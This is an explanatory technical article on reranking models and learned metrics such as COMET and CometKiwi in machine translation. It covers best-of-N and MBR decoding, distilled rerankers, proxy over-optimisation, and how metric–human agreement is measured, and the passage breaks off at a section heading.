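# Learned reranking models as proxies for text quality: agreement with COMET and human judgment, and the risk of over-optimisation

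## What a reranker does and what its score stands for

A reranker is a model that scores several candidates, the alternative texts a system has generated for one input, so that the system can output the one with the highest score. Most of what researchers know about rerankers comes from machine translation. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) note in *Quit While You're Ahead* that nearly all the top systems in recent competitions at WMT, the field's annual conference, used reranking, either while translating or to build training data.

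The score is a proxy for the quality of the text as competent readers judge it, but several steps separate it from their judgments. Many translation systems select translations with COMET, a family of neural metrics trained on human ratings, or with a related metric. Rerankers that use less compute are small models trained on COMET's scores.

The German sentence "Der Ausbruch sei 'mit Ansage' gekommen" can illustrate all of this. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (Freitag, Grangier and colleagues, 2021) gives three English versions of it. "Mit Ansage" literally means "with announcement", but Germans use it for something that anyone could see coming.

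| English version | Who wrote it | Log-probability under the translation model |
|---|---|---|
| The outbreak came "with announcement". | the model | −2.82 |
| The outbreak occurred "predictably". | a person | −18.1 |
| The outbreak happened "on cue." | a person | −18.74 |

All three count as candidates from here on, because a model could in principle generate any of them. Strictly, only the first is a candidate, since people wrote the other two.

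### Why the most probable translation is often not the best

A translation model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole translation $y$ of a source $x$ is the product of these, or in logarithms a sum:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_j \log p(y_j \mid y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}, x)$$

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step. Beam search keeps several of the most probable partial translations and extends them in parallel. Both are attempts to find the most probable translation overall, on the assumption that it will also be the best.

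In the example, the literal version is the worst of the three translations. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the model gives it about four million times the probability of "predictably". Freitag and colleagues say this is because the literal version uses the most frequent and direct words, while the good translations need rarer ones.

The sum above favours short outputs because every additional token lowers it. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) used a search procedure guaranteed to find the most probable output to translate 2,169 English sentences into German. For 51.8% of them, the most probable output was the empty string. Ordinary beam search never returned an empty translation, but only because it failed to find the most probable output for 57.7% of the sentences. With a larger model, the empty string was still the most probable output for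 about a quarter of the sentences.

A second reason is that the probability is spread over a very large number of translations. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, drew 1,000 random translations per sentence from their models. For news text between English and German, the distinct translations in a sample together covered less than a tenth of the total probability on average, and for 46.7% of the English sentences all 1,000 German translations were different. "Predictably", "on cue" and a dozen other good renderings divide the probability of the right reading among them, while a stock literal phrase can get its whole share in a single wording, so being the most probable translation is little evidence of quality.

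In the same experiments, however, Eikema and Aziz used an oracle to pick the best of up to 30 random samples by comparing each with a human translation, and in most settings its pick matched or beat beam search. The samples therefore included good translations, but there was still no way to recognise them without a human translation.

These were models of the late 2010s, but the mismatch persists in large language models. Wu, Lei and Monz (2025), in *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs*, tested a strong 7-billion-parameter translation model and found that beam search scored below simply sampling ten translations and keeping the one that a learned metric scored highest. (COMET did the judging and a close relative of COMET did the selecting, so the comparison may flatter selection somewhat.)

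### Two ways of choosing: best-of-N selection and MBR decoding

Best-of-N selection is the simple method. The system generates a set $C$ of $N$ candidates, scores each one on its own, and outputs the highest:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in C} \; q(x, y)$$

Here $q$ has to be a quality estimation (QE) model, which scores a translation without a reference (a human translation to compare it with), because a system translating new text has no reference. The model scores each of the $N$ candidates once, so the outbreak sentence needs three scorings and a list of 1,000 candidates needs 1,000.

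Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding gets round the missing reference differently. Ideally one would choose the candidate most similar, on average, to all the translations that good translators might write. Nobody has those, so MBR decoding uses the model's own candidates in their place. Each candidate $h$ gets a score from a utility metric $u$ against every candidate $y$ in the set, and the one with the highest average wins:

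$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{h \in C} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{y \in C} u(h, y)$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the utility metric gives 1 to identical texts, 0.8 to "predictably" against "on cue", 0.6 to "predictably" against "with announcement", and 0.5 to "on cue" against "with announcement". The averages are then 0.80 for "predictably", 0.77 for "on cue" and 0.70 for the literal "with announcement". The two good translations score highest because they are similar to each other. If the model, sampling at random, produces the literal version twice, that version averages 0.775 across the four candidates and "predictably" only 0.75, so MBR decoding selects the mistranslation. MBR decoding favours candidates that resemble the others, so it can select a mistake that the model makes often enough.

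Comparing the samples with each other protects against outliers, because a sample unrelated to the source resembles few of the others and so gets a low average score. Freitag and colleagues point out that best-of-N selection lacks this safeguard, so if the QE model happens to give such a sample a high score, the system outputs it.

MBR decoding requires about $N^2$ scorings for $N$ candidates, so a million for 1,000 candidates. COMET encodes each text separately, so the most computationally intensive part runs only once per candidate, and only the small final network runs a million times. In *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, Fernandes, Farinhas and colleagues (2022) reduced the computation by using QE models to shorten the list before MBR decoding chose among the remaining candidates.

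*When is more search useful?* (Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins, 2026) measures how the COMET score of the selected translation rises with the number of candidates, $N$, up to 1,024 per sentence. For a 2-billion-parameter translation model, about 60% of sentences had reached 95% of their total gain by 128 candidates, and the rest were still improving. With so many candidates to score, the amount of compute the scorer needs matters a good deal. Chen and colleagues, who used up to 512 candidates, left MetricX, Google's family of learned metrics, out of their reranking experiments because its recent models needed too much compute at that scale. A small model that reproduces a large metric's scores is appealing for this reason.

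### How COMET and QE models arrive at a score

Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020) introduced the metric in *COMET*. Its standard form takes the source, the candidate and a reference. In the example, the German sentence is the source, "on cue" might be the candidate and "predictably" might be the reference.

An encoder, in this case a multilingual language model called XLM-RoBERTa, first turns every token of each text into vectors, one from each of its layers. COMET mixes the layers using learned weights and averages over the tokens, which leaves a single vector per text: $s$ for the source, $h$ for the candidate (the "hypothesis") and $r$ for the reference. It then joins these into one long vector,

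$$[\,h;\; r;\; h \odot s;\; h \odot r;\; |h-s|;\; |h-r|\,]$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The products and absolute differences bring out where the candidate departs from the source and from the reference. Finally a small network, the regression head, maps the long vector to one number. Training adjusts the regression head and, after a first pass through the data, the encoder as well, so as to minimise the average of $(\text{predicted score} - \text{human rating})^2$ over translations that people have rated.

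This procedure does not check for errors directly. "With announcement" loses points only if its vector differs from the reference's in ways that went with low ratings in the training data. This helps when the wording differs but the meaning does not. "On cue" shares hardly any words with "predictably" beyond "the outbreak", so a metric that counts matching words would give it little credit, while COMET can place the two close together. The score therefore also reflects whatever patterns the ratings contain. In *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) retrained COMET without the lowest-rated quarter of the English–German data, and the average score of an unchanged set of English–German translations rose from 0.770 to 0.790.

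A QE model scores a translation from the source and the candidate alone. CometKiwi (Rei, Treviso and colleagues, 2022) joins the two texts into one input, so that its encoder can relate the German words to the English ones directly. The vector at the first position summarises the pair, and a two-layer network turns it into a score. The developers first trained the models on 657,000 rated translations in 24 language pairs, with references as extra training material, and then adapted them to newer ratings without references. Without a reference, a QE model must have learned in training that "mit Ansage" is an idiom, whereas COMET could use the word "predictably" in the reference.

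### The ratings these models learn from

*Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) compares the three protocols that matter. In direct assessment (DA), an annotator reads the source and the translation and gives a single score from 0 to 100. This is fast and needs no special training, but scores vary a lot between annotators. DA ratings are still the largest source of training data for metrics, according to Zouhar and colleagues.

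Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), trained annotators mark each error, assign it to a category such as mistranslation or style, and label it minor or major. A formula does the rest:

$$\text{MQM} = -5 \times (\text{major errors}) - 1 \times (\text{minor errors})$$

An annotator who calls "with announcement" a major mistranslation gives the sentence −5, and one who calls it minor gives −1. The penalty also grows with length: a passage with two major errors gets −10, and the same passage written out twice gets −20. Kocmi and colleagues estimate that MQM can cost about ten times as much per passage as DA. (Variants exist. The version in the original COMET work adds a "critical" level with weight 10 and takes sentence length into account.)

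Error Span Annotation (ESA), the protocol that Kocmi and colleagues propose, falls between the two. Annotators mark each error as minor or major, without categorising it, and then give an overall rating from 0 to 100 while looking at their marks. In a trial on 13 sets of English–German translations, ESA ranked 94.9% of the pairs of sets in the same order as the official WMT MQM ratings. A new round of MQM annotation also agreed with the official ratings on 94.9% of the pairs.

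Annotators can agree on which system is better but disagree widely about individual texts. The official WMT annotators marked an average of 3.37 errors per passage, while other professionals using MQM on the same passages in the new round marked 0.53. Kocmi and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to who the annotators were. A metric trained on one group's ratings also learns that group's strictness.

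The protocols also rank translations differently. The 13 sets included one human translation, which MQM annotators placed clearly first and DA annotators placed in a second group. Kocmi and colleagues suspect that DA is more sensitive to fluency and style, where most of the human translation's marked faults lay. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) criticises MQM and ESA for leaning heavily towards accuracy, ESA because its instructions ask about preservation of meaning and MQM because most major errors are accuracy errors. A reader might find "on cue" livelier than "predictably", or too flippant for an outbreak, but an annotator checking for meaning could accept both without marking an error.

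### A chain of stand-ins, and two ways for it to fail

For a small reranker trained on COMET, then, three approximations lie between the score and the reader. The reranker approximates COMET, COMET approximates annotators' scores, and those scores approximate quality for readers. Write $R$, $C$, $H$ and $Q$ for the four quantities, and suppose for a moment that they share a scale. The reranker's total error on a given candidate is

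$$R - Q = (R - C) + (C - H) + (H - Q)$$

A reranker that copied COMET perfectly would make the first bracket zero and leave the other two unchanged. If COMET scores "with announcement" too high, a perfect copy does too. Best-of-N selection that uses CometKiwi directly has no copying step, but CometKiwi's error against the annotators and the gap between annotators and readers both remain.

Suppose a system replaces its usual output (for example, from greedy decoding) with the highest-scoring candidate. Let $\Delta P$ be the resulting change in the proxy score and $\Delta Q$ the change in true quality.

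- **Overstatement** means that the proxy score rises by more than true quality does: $\Delta P > 0$ and $\Delta P > \Delta Q$.
- **Degradation** means that true quality falls while the proxy score rises: $\Delta P > 0$ and $\Delta Q < 0$. This is over-optimisation in the strict sense.

Suppose a reranker changes "with announcement" to "predictably", and the score rises by twice the improvement that readers would see. This is overstatement, although the change was still worth making. It would be degradation if greedy decoding had already produced "predictably" and the reranker replaced it with "with announcement" at a higher score. Every degradation is also an overstatement, but evidence that a score is inflated does not by itself show that the texts got worse.

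Degradation and overstatement also need different evidence. To show degradation, it is enough that the metric rises while human ratings fall. Showing overstatement requires a common scale for the two, and a hundredth of a COMET point doesn't correspond to a fixed number of MQM errors, let alone a fixed change in readers' satisfaction. Freitag and colleagues found clear degradation when they used a 2021 QE version of COMET to pick from 1,000 random samples per sentence. The average QE score rose to 12.8, from 10.9 with beam search, while professional translators' ratings fell from 4.47 to 3.44 on a scale from 0 to 6. Some of the selected translations had nothing to do with the source.

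## How rerankers are trained to imitate COMET

Around 2004, statistical translation systems produced long lists of candidates, and researchers trained linear models on hand-designed features to choose among them. *Discriminative Reranking for Neural Machine Translation* (Lee, Auli and Ranzato, 2021) revived the idea with a large neural network as the reranker. The translation system generates candidates for source texts that already have a human translation, a metric scores each candidate against that reference, and the reranker learns to predict the scores from the source and candidate alone. The same method works for imitating COMET if COMET replaces the paper's metric.

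The metric that Lee and colleagues used was BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a reference. For each source they took 50 candidates from beam search and rescaled the BLEU scores so that the best candidate in the list had 1 and the worst 0. They turned these rescaled scores $m_i$ into target probabilities, with a constant $T$ that controls how strongly the target favours the top candidates:

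$$p_i = \frac{\exp(m_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(m_j/T)}$$

The network scores each candidate, and the same kind of formula converts these scores into probabilities. Training brings them closer to the probabilities derived from COMET. Because of the rescaling, identifying a source as easy to translate does not reduce the training loss. The network learns only which candidates are better for a given source, which is all a reranker needs.

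On German–English test sets, combining the reranker with the translation model's probability raised BLEU from 27.7 to 31.5. An oracle that picked the candidate with the highest BLEU reached 37.4, so the reranker achieved about two-fifths of the possible gain. Lee and colleagues also trained a version on TER, which counts the edits needed to turn a translation into the reference (lower is better). The BLEU-trained version scored 31.5 BLEU and 54.1 TER, and the TER-trained version scored 30.7 and 53.5. Both beat beam search on both metrics, but each outperformed the other on the metric it was trained to predict.

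Other researchers trained their rerankers differently. In *Energy-Based Reranking*, Bhattacharyya, Rooshenas and colleagues (2021) trained on pairs of sampled translations so that the one with the higher BLEU would get the better score by some margin. Their score is an average over the translation's tokens, which will be useful below. *A Simple Baseline for Beam Search Reranking* (2022) describes fine-tuning a copy of the translation model to predict the BLEU of the original model's translations of its own training set. This requires no additional data and no larger model.

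### A score that adds up token by token

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (*EEL*, 2023) replaced BLEU with COMET as the training target. They used reference translations to compute COMET scores for about 958,000 translations from WMT's 2017 to 2021 direct-assessment data. They then fine-tuned the base-sized XLM-RoBERTa to predict these scores from the source and the translation.

COMET's scores depend on the reference translation, which the reranker doesn't have. COMET might score "on cue" higher against the reference "predictably" than against "as everyone had foreseen", but the reranker must give it the same score in both cases. If training minimises squared error, as COMET's own training does, the ideal prediction is the average COMET score over all the references that translators might have written for that source, so even a perfect reranker of this kind would disagree with COMET on individual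 candidates.

What sets the model apart is that it is a token-factored reranker, meaning that its score is a sum of separate contributions from the tokens, here divided by their number $n$:

$$S(x, y) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} s\big(f(x, y_1, \dots, y_k)\big)$$

Here $f$ is the encoder's vector for the $k$-th token, and $s$ turns it into a number using a summary vector of the source. The encoder computes each token's vector only from the source and the tokens up to that point. Standard COMET pools the tokens first, so its score doesn't split up this way.

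A score that is the sum of token scores makes it possible to search a lattice. A lattice is a graph in which every path from start to end is one candidate, and candidates share their common tokens. If any of "came", "occurred" and "happened" can go with any of "with announcement", "predictably" and "on cue" in the outbreak sentence, there are nine candidates. Written out separately, they have 51 tokens (counting words and full stops), but the lattice needs only 11. The savings grow quickly as lattices get larger. The lattices that Singhal and colleagues built held between 1,000 and 4,000 candidates of about 40 tokens each, in an average of 431 nodes.

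Dynamic programming then finds the best path without listing the candidates. It moves through the lattice from left to right and keeps, for each token, only the best-scoring path that leads to it. If "The outbreak occurred" has a higher total than "The outbreak came" and "The outbreak happened", the algorithm keeps only the path through "occurred" when it reaches "predictably", because any continuation would add the same amount to all three.

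Strictly, this requires "predictably" to have one score, but it has three because the encoder gives it a different vector after each verb. Singhal and colleagues therefore choose one predecessor for each token at random and block the encoder's access to the others. The scores are then correct for candidates that follow the chosen links and approximate for the rest. To reduce the error, they run the procedure with eight sets of random choices and keep the best path. Letting tokens also depend on later words made the approximation worse, so the reranker uses only earlier words as context.

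For French–English, scoring every candidate in a lattice separately took an average of 17.95 seconds per source, compared with 0.09 seconds for a single pass over the lattice and 0.25 seconds for eight. Generating the lattice took about four seconds, so reranking in one or eight passes was no longer the slowest step. The selected candidate's average reranker score was 0.605 with random choice, 0.720 with eight passes and 0.743 when every candidate was scored separately.

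### How much of COMET the reranker recovers

Singhal and colleagues then measured the COMET score of the selected translations on 500 sources for each language pair. In these tests they added the translation model's log-probability, with a weight of 0.75, to the reranker's score. The oracle in the last row picks the translation with the highest COMET score against the human reference.

| Choice among the lattice's candidates | French–English | English–German | English–Russian |
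|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.598 | 0.419 | 0.445 |
| Most probable | 0.660 | 0.493 | 0.545 |
| Reranker, eight passes | 0.674 | 0.545 | 0.593 |
| Reranker, every candidate scored | 0.698 | 0.574 | 0.614 |
| Oracle | 0.789 | 0.677 | 0.775 |

When the reranker scored every candidate, it covered between 50% and 60% of the distance from a random choice to the oracle. Part of that gain is not due to the reranker, because the most probable candidate already covers some of the distance. The most probable of 50 candidates from ordinary beam search scored 0.680 for French–English and 0.564 for English–German, both better than the fast search's eight-pass results. The lattice and the fast search did better than beam search only for Russian, where beam search scored 0.518.

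Singhal and colleagues compared the reranker with a standard QE model, COMET-QE, whose selections averaged 0.699, 0.598 and 0.650 on the three language pairs. The token-factored reranker was about 0.02 lower on average. The factoring itself probably didn't cause the gap. When they rebuilt COMET-QE in token-factored form and fine-tuned it, its reranking results and its correlations with human ratings hardly changed (Spearman's coefficient for the correlation with human ratings went from 0.479 to 0.477).

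COMET-QE was slightly better than the new reranker at finding translations that COMET rates highly, even though COMET-QE was trained on human ratings and the reranker was trained on COMET's scores. COMET and COMET-QE belong to the same family and have similar training data, so they may be similar enough that training a smaller model to imitate COMET adds little except speed.

On validation data, the reranker's scores correlated with COMET's at 0.879 (Pearson), 0.854 (Spearman) and 0.690 (Kendall). Kendall's coefficient is the share of pairs that two scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so without ties, 0.690 means the same order for about 85% of pairs. These correlations look high for a reranker that gets only halfway to the oracle, but the validation set mixes translations of many sources, and a model can do well on it partly by recognising which sources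 are hard. Lee and colleagues' rescaling stopped that ability from helping a model match the training target, but it can still raise the correlations reported here.

A model's correlation with a metric over a mixed set of texts is a poor guide to how well it will rerank. Another of Singhal and colleagues' rerankers imitated PARENT, a metric for sentences generated from tables of facts, and its Pearson correlation with PARENT was only 0.646. Yet its selections covered about 64% of the gap between random and oracle selection, more than the COMET reranker's did on any language pair, though the tasks differ, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable.

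A French sentence from their examples shows the effect of imitating COMET. The source says that several things have long put the American economy in danger. The most probable candidate was "The U.S. economy has long been threatened by several factors", which COMET scored at 0.420. The reranker chose "For a long time, several factors have threatened the US economy", which scored 0.683. It clearly succeeded in imitating COMET, but it is doubtful that readers would see an improvement, since the two sentences mean the same and the rejected one is, if anything, more natural English.

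### A closer copy can agree less with people

Cheng, Züfle and colleagues (2024), in *A Bayesian Optimization Approach to Machine Translation Reranking*, measured how well the same small models agreed with both COMET and human judgment. They wanted a stand-in for CometKiwi that needed less compute, and trained models of two sizes, a small one based on the MiniLM encoder and a medium one based on XLM-RoBERTa base. They trained one version of each on human ratings of WMT translations, as CometKiwi had been. The other version was distilled from CometKiwi, meaning that it learned to reproduce CometKiwi's scores for translations sampled from a language model.

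The table gives the time needed to score 10,000 translations and the agreement with human ratings and with CometKiwi, measured by Kendall coefficients. "Test set" means the translations that people rated at WMT in 2023. "Candidates" means up to 200 sampled translations of the same source, and here the coefficient is computed for each source and then averaged.

| Model | Seconds per 10,000 | Humans, test set | CometKiwi, test set | CometKiwi, candidates |
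|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi | 51.38 | 0.245 | 1 | 1 |
| Small, from human ratings | 7.13 | 0.193 | 0.314 | 0.350 |
| Small, distilled | 7.13 | 0.169 | 0.488 | 0.620 |
| Medium, from human ratings | 18.71 | 0.199 | 0.320 | 0.448 |
| Medium, distilled | 18.71 | 0.188 | 0.572 | 0.680 |

For the small model, distillation raised agreement with CometKiwi on the test set from 0.314 to 0.488 but lowered agreement with people from 0.193 to 0.169. The medium model's agreement with CometKiwi also rose, and its agreement with people fell by less.

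This is possible because CometKiwi's scores contain both good judgments and mistakes, and a copy can pick up either. Some arithmetic shows in what proportion. If there are no ties, the rise of 0.174 means that out of every 1,000 pairs of translations, the distilled model puts 87 more in CometKiwi's order. The fall of 0.024 means that it puts 12 fewer in the human order. Let $a$ be the additional matches on pairs where CometKiwi agrees with people, and $b$ the additional matches on pairs where it doesn't. Each of the first kind is also a gain in agreement with people, and each of the second kind is a loss:

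$$a + b = 87, \qquad a - b = -12$$

So $a$ is about 37 and $b$ about 50. More than half of what the small model gained in resemblance to CometKiwi was resemblance to its mistakes. For the medium model the same calculation gives about 60 and 66. (Human ratings do contain ties, so these are rough figures.)

One possible explanation is that a small model has to simplify, and reproduces CometKiwi's broad tendencies, such as favouring certain kinds of phrasing, more easily than its finer distinctions in meaning. Cheng and colleagues don't test this. Their distilled models also differ from the human-trained ones in both the scores and the texts they learned from. The human-trained models learned from WMT translations, which the test set also contains, while the distilled ones learned only from samples from a language model. Some of the loss may therefore come from the unfamiliar texts.

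At some point, closer imitation must raise agreement with people again, because a perfect copy of CometKiwi would agree with them at 0.245, better than any of the small models. But we can't tell from a rise in agreement with the metric alone whether agreement with people has risen or fallen.

Cheng and colleagues also tried keeping the original WMT translations and replacing only the human ratings with CometKiwi's scores. The resulting models agreed less well with CometKiwi on sampled candidates than models trained on sampled translations did. This is unsurprising, because WMT translations come from a variety of systems and may differ a great deal, while a reranker has to choose among samples from one model, many of which differ by a word or two. A model trained only to tell a good system's output from a bad one's has had little training in choosing between "occurred predictably" and "happened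 predictably". Samples are also cheap to label, because CometKiwi can score any number of them without an annotator.

The 0.620 and 0.680 in the last column are therefore the most relevant figures for reranking, and they are much better than the human-trained models' figures. There is no corresponding column for agreement with human ratings because nobody rated the sampled candidates. The loss of human agreement was measured on the WMT test set, and it could be smaller or larger among candidates for the same source.

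A model can also resemble a larger one without learning from its scores. COMET's encoder has 24 layers, and Zouhar, Züfle and colleagues (2025), in *Early-Exit and Instant Confidence Translation Quality Estimation*, trained a QE version that gives a score after each of them, so that the computation can stop early. The training compares every layer's score with the human rating:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_{i=1}^{24} (\text{human rating} - \text{score after layer } i)^2$$

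| Layer | Correlation with the final layer's score | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.207 |
| 9 | 0.69 | 0.221 |
| 13 | 0.85 | 0.278 |
| 17 | 0.89 | 0.281 |
| 21 | 0.99 | 0.312 |
| 24 | 1.00 | 0.309 |

(These are Pearson correlations, so they can't be compared directly with the Kendall coefficients above.) In this model, the two kinds of agreement rise together through nearly all the layers. Each layer's scores resemble the final layer's because both were trained on the same ratings, and training doesn't reward an early layer for reproducing the final layer's mistakes. Training the early layers to give scores slightly reduces the final layer's agreement with human ratings. Its correlation is 0.309, against 0.327 for an ordinary model trained under the same conditions but scored only at the end. The ordinary model is much worse halfway through, with a correlation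 of 0.176 at layer 13, against 0.278 for the early-exit model.

### Using the cheap score to decide what to score properly

In Cheng and colleagues' system, the distilled model helps decide which candidates CometKiwi scores, and CometKiwi then chooses the translation from among them. An error in the distilled model's imitation of CometKiwi can therefore make the system miss a good candidate, but it can't make a bad one win.

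The search relies on similar translations tending to get similar scores. CometKiwi first scores 10 candidates. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts unknown values from known ones nearby, then estimates the score of every other candidate and the uncertainty of each estimate. If "The outbreak occurred predictably" has scored well, the estimate for "The outbreak happened predictably" goes up. The similarity of two candidates depends on the distance between their vectors, which the translation model already computed while generating them.

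CometKiwi next scores the candidate with the highest expected improvement, where $f(y)$ is the unknown score and $f^{+}$ the best score so far:

$$\text{EI}(y) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(f(y) - f^{+},\, 0)\big]$$

This is high for candidates whose estimate is either promising or very uncertain, so the search doesn't get stuck among variants of the first good candidate it finds. Each new score changes the estimates, and the procedure repeats until the budget runs out.

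The distilled model's scores are used as additional, less reliable observations. When the distilled model gives a candidate a high score, the estimates for that candidate and its neighbours rise by an amount that depends on how closely the model and CometKiwi have agreed on validation data.

Cheng and colleagues tested this on lists of 200 samples per source, of which about 178 were distinct. Scoring all of them gave an average CometKiwi score of 0.8216. Scoring only 70 gave 0.8149 when they were chosen at random and 0.8210 when the Bayesian search chose them without a proxy, so a proxy could add little at that point. Proxies helped more when only 20 samples were scored. The search then reached 0.8121 without a proxy, 0.8165 with the small distilled model and 0.8182 with the medium one. Proxies that agreed poorly with CometKiwi did not help. For example, adding the translation model's average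 log-probability, which had an agreement of 0.191 with CometKiwi, made almost no difference.

Another, simpler way to use a proxy is to score the whole list with it and pass only the top candidates to CometKiwi. With the medium model and the top 50 candidates, this gave 0.8201, matching the Bayesian search with 50 scorings and no proxy.

The savings in running time are modest. For 350 sources, the full procedure took 985 seconds when CometKiwi scored everything and 874 seconds with the search and 50 small-model scores per source, a reduction of 11%. Generating the candidates took 701 seconds in both cases, and the time spent on everything after that fell by almost 40%.

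Zouhar and colleagues apply a similar idea to the layers of their early-exit model. All 200 candidates go through the first layer. The system then repeatedly computes one more layer for the candidate whose current score plus a margin for its predicted error is highest. Weak candidates therefore go through only a few layers, and the full computation is kept for those that could still score highest. The average score of the selected translation hardly fell when the system used 60% of the compute needed to score every candidate with all layers.

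Unlike in the Bayesian search, the chosen candidate may never have gone through the last layers. Some of the compute can also be saved without these methods. Zouhar and colleagues cite earlier work in which storing COMET's numbers at half the usual precision halved the compute and barely worsened its scores.

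## How agreement between two scores is measured

The Pearson, Spearman and Kendall coefficients all run from −1 to 1, but they measure different aspects of agreement. For Singhal and colleagues' reranker, they ranged from 0.69 to 0.88 on the same texts and scores. The choice of texts can affect the result even more than the choice of coefficient.

### Three coefficients on five candidates

Suppose annotators and a metric have both scored five candidates for one source.

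| Candidate | Human score | Metric score | Human rank | Metric rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 0.86 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 88 | 0.88 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 85 | 0.87 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 70 | 0.80 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 40 | 0.60 | 5 | 5 |

Write $h_i$ and $m_i$ for the human and metric scores of candidate $i$, and $\bar h$ and $\bar m$ for their averages. Pearson's coefficient measures how close the points $(h_i, m_i)$ come to a straight line:

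$$r = \frac{\sum_i (h_i - \bar h)(m_i - \bar m)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i - \bar h)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (m_i - \bar m)^2}}$$

Pearson's coefficient here is about 0.99. Candidate E is far below average on both scores, and it alone accounts for 72% of the sum in the numerator. The coefficient doesn't depend on the units or zero point of either score, so it would still be about 0.99 if the metric added 0.1 to every score or doubled every difference between scores.

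Spearman's coefficient is Pearson's applied to the ranks. With $n$ candidates, no ties, and $d_i$ the difference between the two ranks of candidate $i$, it simplifies to

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 6}{5 \times 24} = 0.7$$

This measure ignores the size of the gaps between scores. The metric ranks C above A, and this error would lower the agreement by the same amount if annotators had given C a 71.

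Kendall's coefficient compares the candidates two at a time. With $C$ pairs in the same order (concordant), $D$ in opposite orders (discordant) and no ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D} = \frac{8 - 2}{10} = 0.6$$

The two discordant pairs are A–B and A–C. Pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in the right order, is therefore 80%, and in general $\tau = 2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1$. This conversion helps in interpreting small coefficients. *In the Blind* (2026) reports 56–58% accuracy for three learned metrics, which is a Kendall coefficient of only 0.12 to 0.16. Kendall's coefficient also ignores the size of the gaps, as well as where in the ranking a mistake occurs. Swapping D and E would lower the coefficient as much as swapping A and B, although only the second swap could change which candidate a reranker outputs.

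Among the top three candidates, Kendall's coefficient is −1/3 and Pearson's is −0.40, so the metric orders them worse than chance. It selects B, the second best, which is only two points below A. A random choice among all five candidates would average 74.6. The metric is still useful here because it avoids selecting D or E.

### Which texts to compare

A test set has many sources, usually with translations from several systems. Let $h_{ij}$ and $m_{ij}$ be the scores of system $i$'s translation of source $j$, with $N$ systems and $M$ sources. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, set out the possible groupings. Pooled correlation puts all $N \times M$ translations into a single calculation. Within-source correlation takes each source separately and averages the results:

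$$\frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \text{Corr}\big(\{(h_{ij}, m_{ij})\}_{i=1}^{N}\big)$$

Within-system correlation does the same for each system across its translations of different sources. These are all segment-level measures. System-level correlation averages each system's scores over the whole test set, then compares the $N$ averages.

A metric that is useless for reranking can still have a very high pooled correlation. In this made-up example, each cell gives one candidate's human score, then its metric score.

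| Source | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 | Candidate 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A simple greeting | 96 / 0.91 | 94 / 0.89 | 92 / 0.92 | 90 / 0.90 |
| A news sentence | 80 / 0.80 | 78 / 0.82 | 76 / 0.79 | 74 / 0.81 |
| The outbreak idiom | 60 / 0.71 | 58 / 0.69 | 56 / 0.72 | 54 / 0.70 |

Over all 12 candidates, Pearson's coefficient is 0.98 and Kendall's is 0.73, but only because the metric scores the easy greetings above the hard idioms. Within each source, all three coefficients are exactly 0. The candidates the metric would select average 75.3 in the human scores, slightly less than the 75.7 of a random choice.

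The pooled figure is so high because 48 of the 66 pairs compare translations of different sources. The imbalance is far greater in a realistic test set. With 1,000 sources and ten candidates for each, fewer than one pair in 1,000 compares candidates for the same source. The same problem affects Pearson's coefficient. Although it isn't defined in terms of pairs, DiIanni and Deutsch (2025) prove in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* that it has the same value for raw scores as for the differences between all pairs of scores.

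Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024), in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, introduced "sentinel" metrics to expose such flaws. One takes only the source as input, so it gives every candidate translation of that source the same score. On English–German data from WMT 2024, DiIanni and Deutsch found that this sentinel had a within-source correlation of 0 but a pooled Pearson coefficient of 0.262, which ranked it 13th of 26 metrics and ahead of CometKiwi.

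Pooling can also raise a metric's correlation if its scores reflect which system produced a translation. *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026) pools about 56,000 outputs from ten systems and finds Spearman coefficients between 0.30 and 0.53 for four metrics, but near zero within each of the two strongest systems.

Pooling can also lower a metric's measured agreement with human judgment. De Gibert and de Gibert (2026), in *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto*, had an annotator rank three translations of each sentence. For Esperanto–Spanish, COMET's Kendall coefficient was 0.42 within sentences and 0.18 when pooled across them, in absolute value (the sign depends on whether rank 1 counts as high or low). This is probably because the human ranks restart at 1 for every sentence and so contain no information about which sentences are easy, while COMET's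 scores still vary with the sentence.

Within-source correlation has a weakness of its own, which is that each calculation uses few texts. If all but one of the translations of a source are perfect and the last has a trivial error, Pearson's coefficient treats that error as an extreme value, because it rescales each source separately. DiIanni and Deutsch propose Pairwise Difference Pearson as a remedy. It takes the score differences between candidates for the same source and puts the differences from all sources into one calculation:

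$$\text{PDP} = \frac{\sum_j \sum_{i<k} (h_{ij} - h_{kj})(m_{ij} - m_{kj})}{\sqrt{\sum_j \sum_{i<k} (h_{ij} - h_{kj})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j \sum_{i<k} (m_{ij} - m_{kj})^2}}$$

Serious errors then count for much more than trivial ones, and the source-only sentinel still gets 0. However, the measure is sensitive to outliers, since one extreme score anywhere in the test set can dominate the sums.

### Narrow ranges lower the correlation

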